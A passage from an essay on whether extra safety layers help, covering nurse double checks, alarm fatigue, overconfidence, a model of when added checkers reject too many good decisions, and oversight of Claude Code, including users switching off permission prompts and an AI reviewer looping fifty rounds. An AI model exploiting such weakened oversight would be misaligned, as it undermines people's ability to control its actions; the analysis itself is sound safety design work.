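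Reviewers can shirk too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed because someone had apparently installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the mistake. He may be right, but if all the reviewers relied on the same wrong drawing, one careful reviewer would probably have missed it too.

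### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have the most direct evidence on adding a second person. Many require two nurses to check a dose before one of them gives it. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

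Double-checking medicines is common, but reviews have found little evidence to support it. *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed 16 articles and found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. In one trial, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) covered 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

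In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%, and a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Among these doses, double checking had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a useful reduction in errors or a modest increase. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of independent checks, because there were so few.

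For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. Errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help, or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes.

A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. This leaves less time for other care, so a required check that prevents few errors can harm patients even if it never causes a wrong dose.

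A small randomised trial had more favourable results. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient in a scenario with two planted errors. Nurses who checked alone caught the wrong dose 9% of the time, compared with 33% for those who double-checked. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. If two nurses had each done as well as one working alone, and had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials. Pairs who double-checked did better than this, so the results show no sign of shirking. However, the sample was small, the nurses knew they were in a study, and every pair told to double-check did so.

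Together, the studies suggest that a second nurse can help, but that a rule requiring two signatures mostly produces primed checks.

### After fifty prompts

Adding an alarm takes some of people's attention away from the existing ones. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused fell from about 17% to about 5%. If earlier prompts caused the whole decline, putting 50 routine questions ahead of the important one would lead people to refuse about 12 fewer of every 100 dangerous commands. Some of the decline may be due to tiredness or a wish to finish. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout.

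Prompts also drive people to avoid the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Norman calls this the "dedicated worker" problem. When a safety measure gets in the way of the job, the people most committed to the job will find a way round it, such as propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

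Unreliable alarms can lead people to ignore accurate ones. In 1989 a British Midland crew had trouble with one engine, shut down the other by mistake, and crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer notes that the vibration gauges indicated the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for unreliability. An alarm can also do harm by drawing too much attention. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines flight became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

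### Feeling safer

In Sagan's third mechanism, an added layer affects decisions that people make elsewhere. NASA had long known that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters were a problem, but it was reassured because each seal had a backup. No failure had got past both seals until January 1986, when one did and the shuttle Challenger was lost. Downer suggests that overconfidence in the second seal may partly explain the decision to launch.

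A new layer leaves an organisation worse off in this way only if people overreact by a lot. In the refund shop, the fraud model cut the bad refunds paid from 20 a month to 8. Suppose the team that runs the refund model then feels safer and tests it less carefully. If both checkers kept the same catch rates, bad proposals would have to rise from 50 to more than 125 a month before the shop paid more bad refunds than it did with one gate. Overcompensation is more likely to use up only part of the benefit. Similarly, in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire, but it left little margin if something else went wrong.

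The danger is greater when people overestimate the new layer. If the fraud model has stopped working and nobody knows, any increase in bad proposals makes the shop worse off than before.

### Work that belongs to nobody

A new layer can lead people to shirk, or put less effort into their own jobs, and it can also leave a job with no owner. The policy manager may assume the fraud model looks for forged photographs, while the team behind the fraud model assumes the rules do. Each might notice that the other seems unconcerned and take that as a sign that all is well, which psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*.

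A human check at the end of a chain can also shift blame without making anything safer. Downer observes that regulators assess an aircraft's reliability separately from its crew's, so a manufacturer can leave an awkward decision to the pilot instead of proving that a machine would get it right. If the pilot then makes a mistake, courts and newspapers rarely blame the manufacturer. The Claude Code team tries to prevent similar confusion about responsibility with a rule that Wang summarises as "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a change stays responsible for it, however many reviewers approved it.

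### Checkers that refuse good decisions

Even if nobody relaxes and no part breaks, a row of checkers can make the output worse by refusing too many good decisions. Han works out when this happens. Let β be the chance that a checker passes a particular good decision (this is unrelated to the beta factor used for valves). Like α, the chance of passing a bad decision, β varies from case to case. For example, a checker may nearly always pass an honest claim with a clear receipt but often refuse one in unusual wording.

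If a share *p* of proposals are good, the share of approved decisions that are good after *k* checkers is

*r_k* = *p* E[β^*k*] / (*p* E[β^*k*] + (1 − *p*) E[α^*k*]).

Another checker raises this share only if, among the decisions that reach it, it passes good ones more often than bad ones. A checker can easily meet that condition on decisions that haven't been checked but fail it on those that have passed five checks, because the bad decisions that remain are the most convincing.

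In the long run, the result depends on cases that nearly every checker passes. Suppose the density of bad decisions near α = 1 falls off as (1 − α)^(*b*_α − 1), and that of good decisions near β = 1 as (1 − β)^(*b*_β − 1). A larger *b* means that such cases are rarer. For a large number of checkers, the log-odds that an approved decision is good are approximately

constant + (*b*_α − *b*_β) ln *k*.

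If *b*_α is larger than *b*_β, more checkers eventually always help. If the two are equal, the benefit levels off. If *b*_α is smaller, good decisions that almost always pass are rarer than bad ones that do, and more checkers eventually do harm.

Han's example uses the same bad decisions as before, with an average miss rate of 30% and *b*_α of about 1.63. The pass rate for good decisions, β, follows a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, so each checker passes two thirds of them on average and *b*_β is 4. Starting with 1,000 good and 1,000 bad proposals gives these results.

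| Checkers | Good decisions approved | Bad decisions approved | Share of approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 462 | 153 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

The fifth checker passes 75.0% of the good decisions that reach it and 74.2% of the bad ones, so it just about helps. The sixth passes 76.5% of the good ones and 77.7% of the bad ones, so it does harm. For beta distributions, Han gives the turning point as

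*k*† = (*a*_α*b*_β − *a*_β*b*_α) / (*b*_α − *b*_β),

which here is (0.7 × 4 − 8 × 1.63) / (1.63 − 4), or about 4.3. Rounding up gives a best number of five. A calculation that assumed independence would predict that nearly every approval was good after 20 checkers.

Five checkers would be a poor choice for most shops, even though they give the most reliable approvals. Going from three to five raises the share of approvals that are good by 1.1 percentage points, but turns away another 149 of the 1,000 honest customers.

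The example is also extreme, since few shops would keep a checker that refuses a third of good refunds. If each checker instead had a 5% chance of refusing any good refund, and the bad refunds stayed the same, the share of approvals that were good would keep rising until the 31st checker. By then the shop would have refused about 80% of its honest customers, and it would have noticed their complaints long before.

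Han's suggestion that false rejects only cause delay if the producer can try again seems too optimistic. If each new attempt comes from the same mix of good and bad, the first to pass 20 checkers will still be good only 62% of the time. It would take about 119 attempts on average to get one past 20 checkers, compared with about nine for five checkers.

### Fifty rounds overnight

Repeated attempts can become very expensive when machines both produce and check the work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

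Suppose a change is already good enough, but the reviewer objects to something with probability *f* in each round, and the agent then edits the code and asks again. The chance of at least 50 objections in a row is *f*^50. If *f* is 50%, that will practically never happen. If *f* is 95%, it happens about 8% of the time, and approval takes 20 rounds on average. A run of 50 objections therefore suggests either a reviewer that almost always objects or an agent whose fixes keep creating new bugs.

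InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A large program contains plenty of old code to criticise, so a reviewer with no limits on what it reviews may never run out of objections.

The team could easily overlook this cost. According to Wang, the team measures human time by counting people's approvals and comments and tracking how long a change waits for a person. An overnight loop between two programs adds little to any of these. The team's limit of three rounds caps the expense, but with *f* at 95%, only about 14% of acceptable changes would pass within three rounds, and somebody would have to decide what to do with the rest.

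### A test for a proposed layer

Before adding a layer, an organisation can estimate which errors it alone would catch, what it would cost, and what new failures it would bring. Write *u* for the number of bad decisions a month that only the new layer would stop, *L* for the loss from each, *g* for the number of good decisions that only it would stop, *H* for the cost of each of those, *c* for the running cost, and *d* for the expected monthly loss from new failures. The layer is worth adding if

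*uL* > *gH* + *c* + *d*.

This formula doesn't include the new checker's overall catch rate, because a checker that catches 90% of bad refunds adds nothing if the existing checkers already catch the same 90%. paddo's log of bugs that a second model found after Claude's review comes closer to measuring *u*.

Suppose the refund shop has its two programs and a clerk who reads every refund above £200. The shop is considering adding a model that detects forged photographs. For a month, it runs the model without letting it stop anything. The model flags 40 refunds that passed every other check, and the accountant finds that 3 were bad, two for £300 each and one for £40. Stopping them would have saved £640. If sorting out each of the 37 wrongful refusals costs £5 and the model costs £100 a month, the shop would gain £355, before allowing for any new failures.

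The shop could do better by using the model only on large refunds. Suppose six of the 40 objections were to refunds above £200, including the two bad £300 refunds. Stopping all six would save £600 but cost £20 for the four wrongful refusals and £100 to run the model. That leaves £480 a month to cover new failures.

Some of these are technical. A phone update might make ordinary photographs look edited, and the model would then reject every large refund until somebody switched it off. The shop should decide in advance who may switch it off.

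Changes in the clerk's behaviour are harder to predict. If the clerk starts to rely on the model and lets through two more bad £300 refunds a month that the model also misses, the shop loses another £600 and the new layer has made it worse off. The month's trial could not reveal this, because the model wasn't stopping anything and the clerk had no reason to rely on it. To test for this, the shop could switch the model on for a random half of weeks, tell the clerk which weeks those are, and plant the same kinds of bad refund whether the model is on or off. If the clerk catches noticeably fewer of them when the model is on, that loss belongs in *d*.
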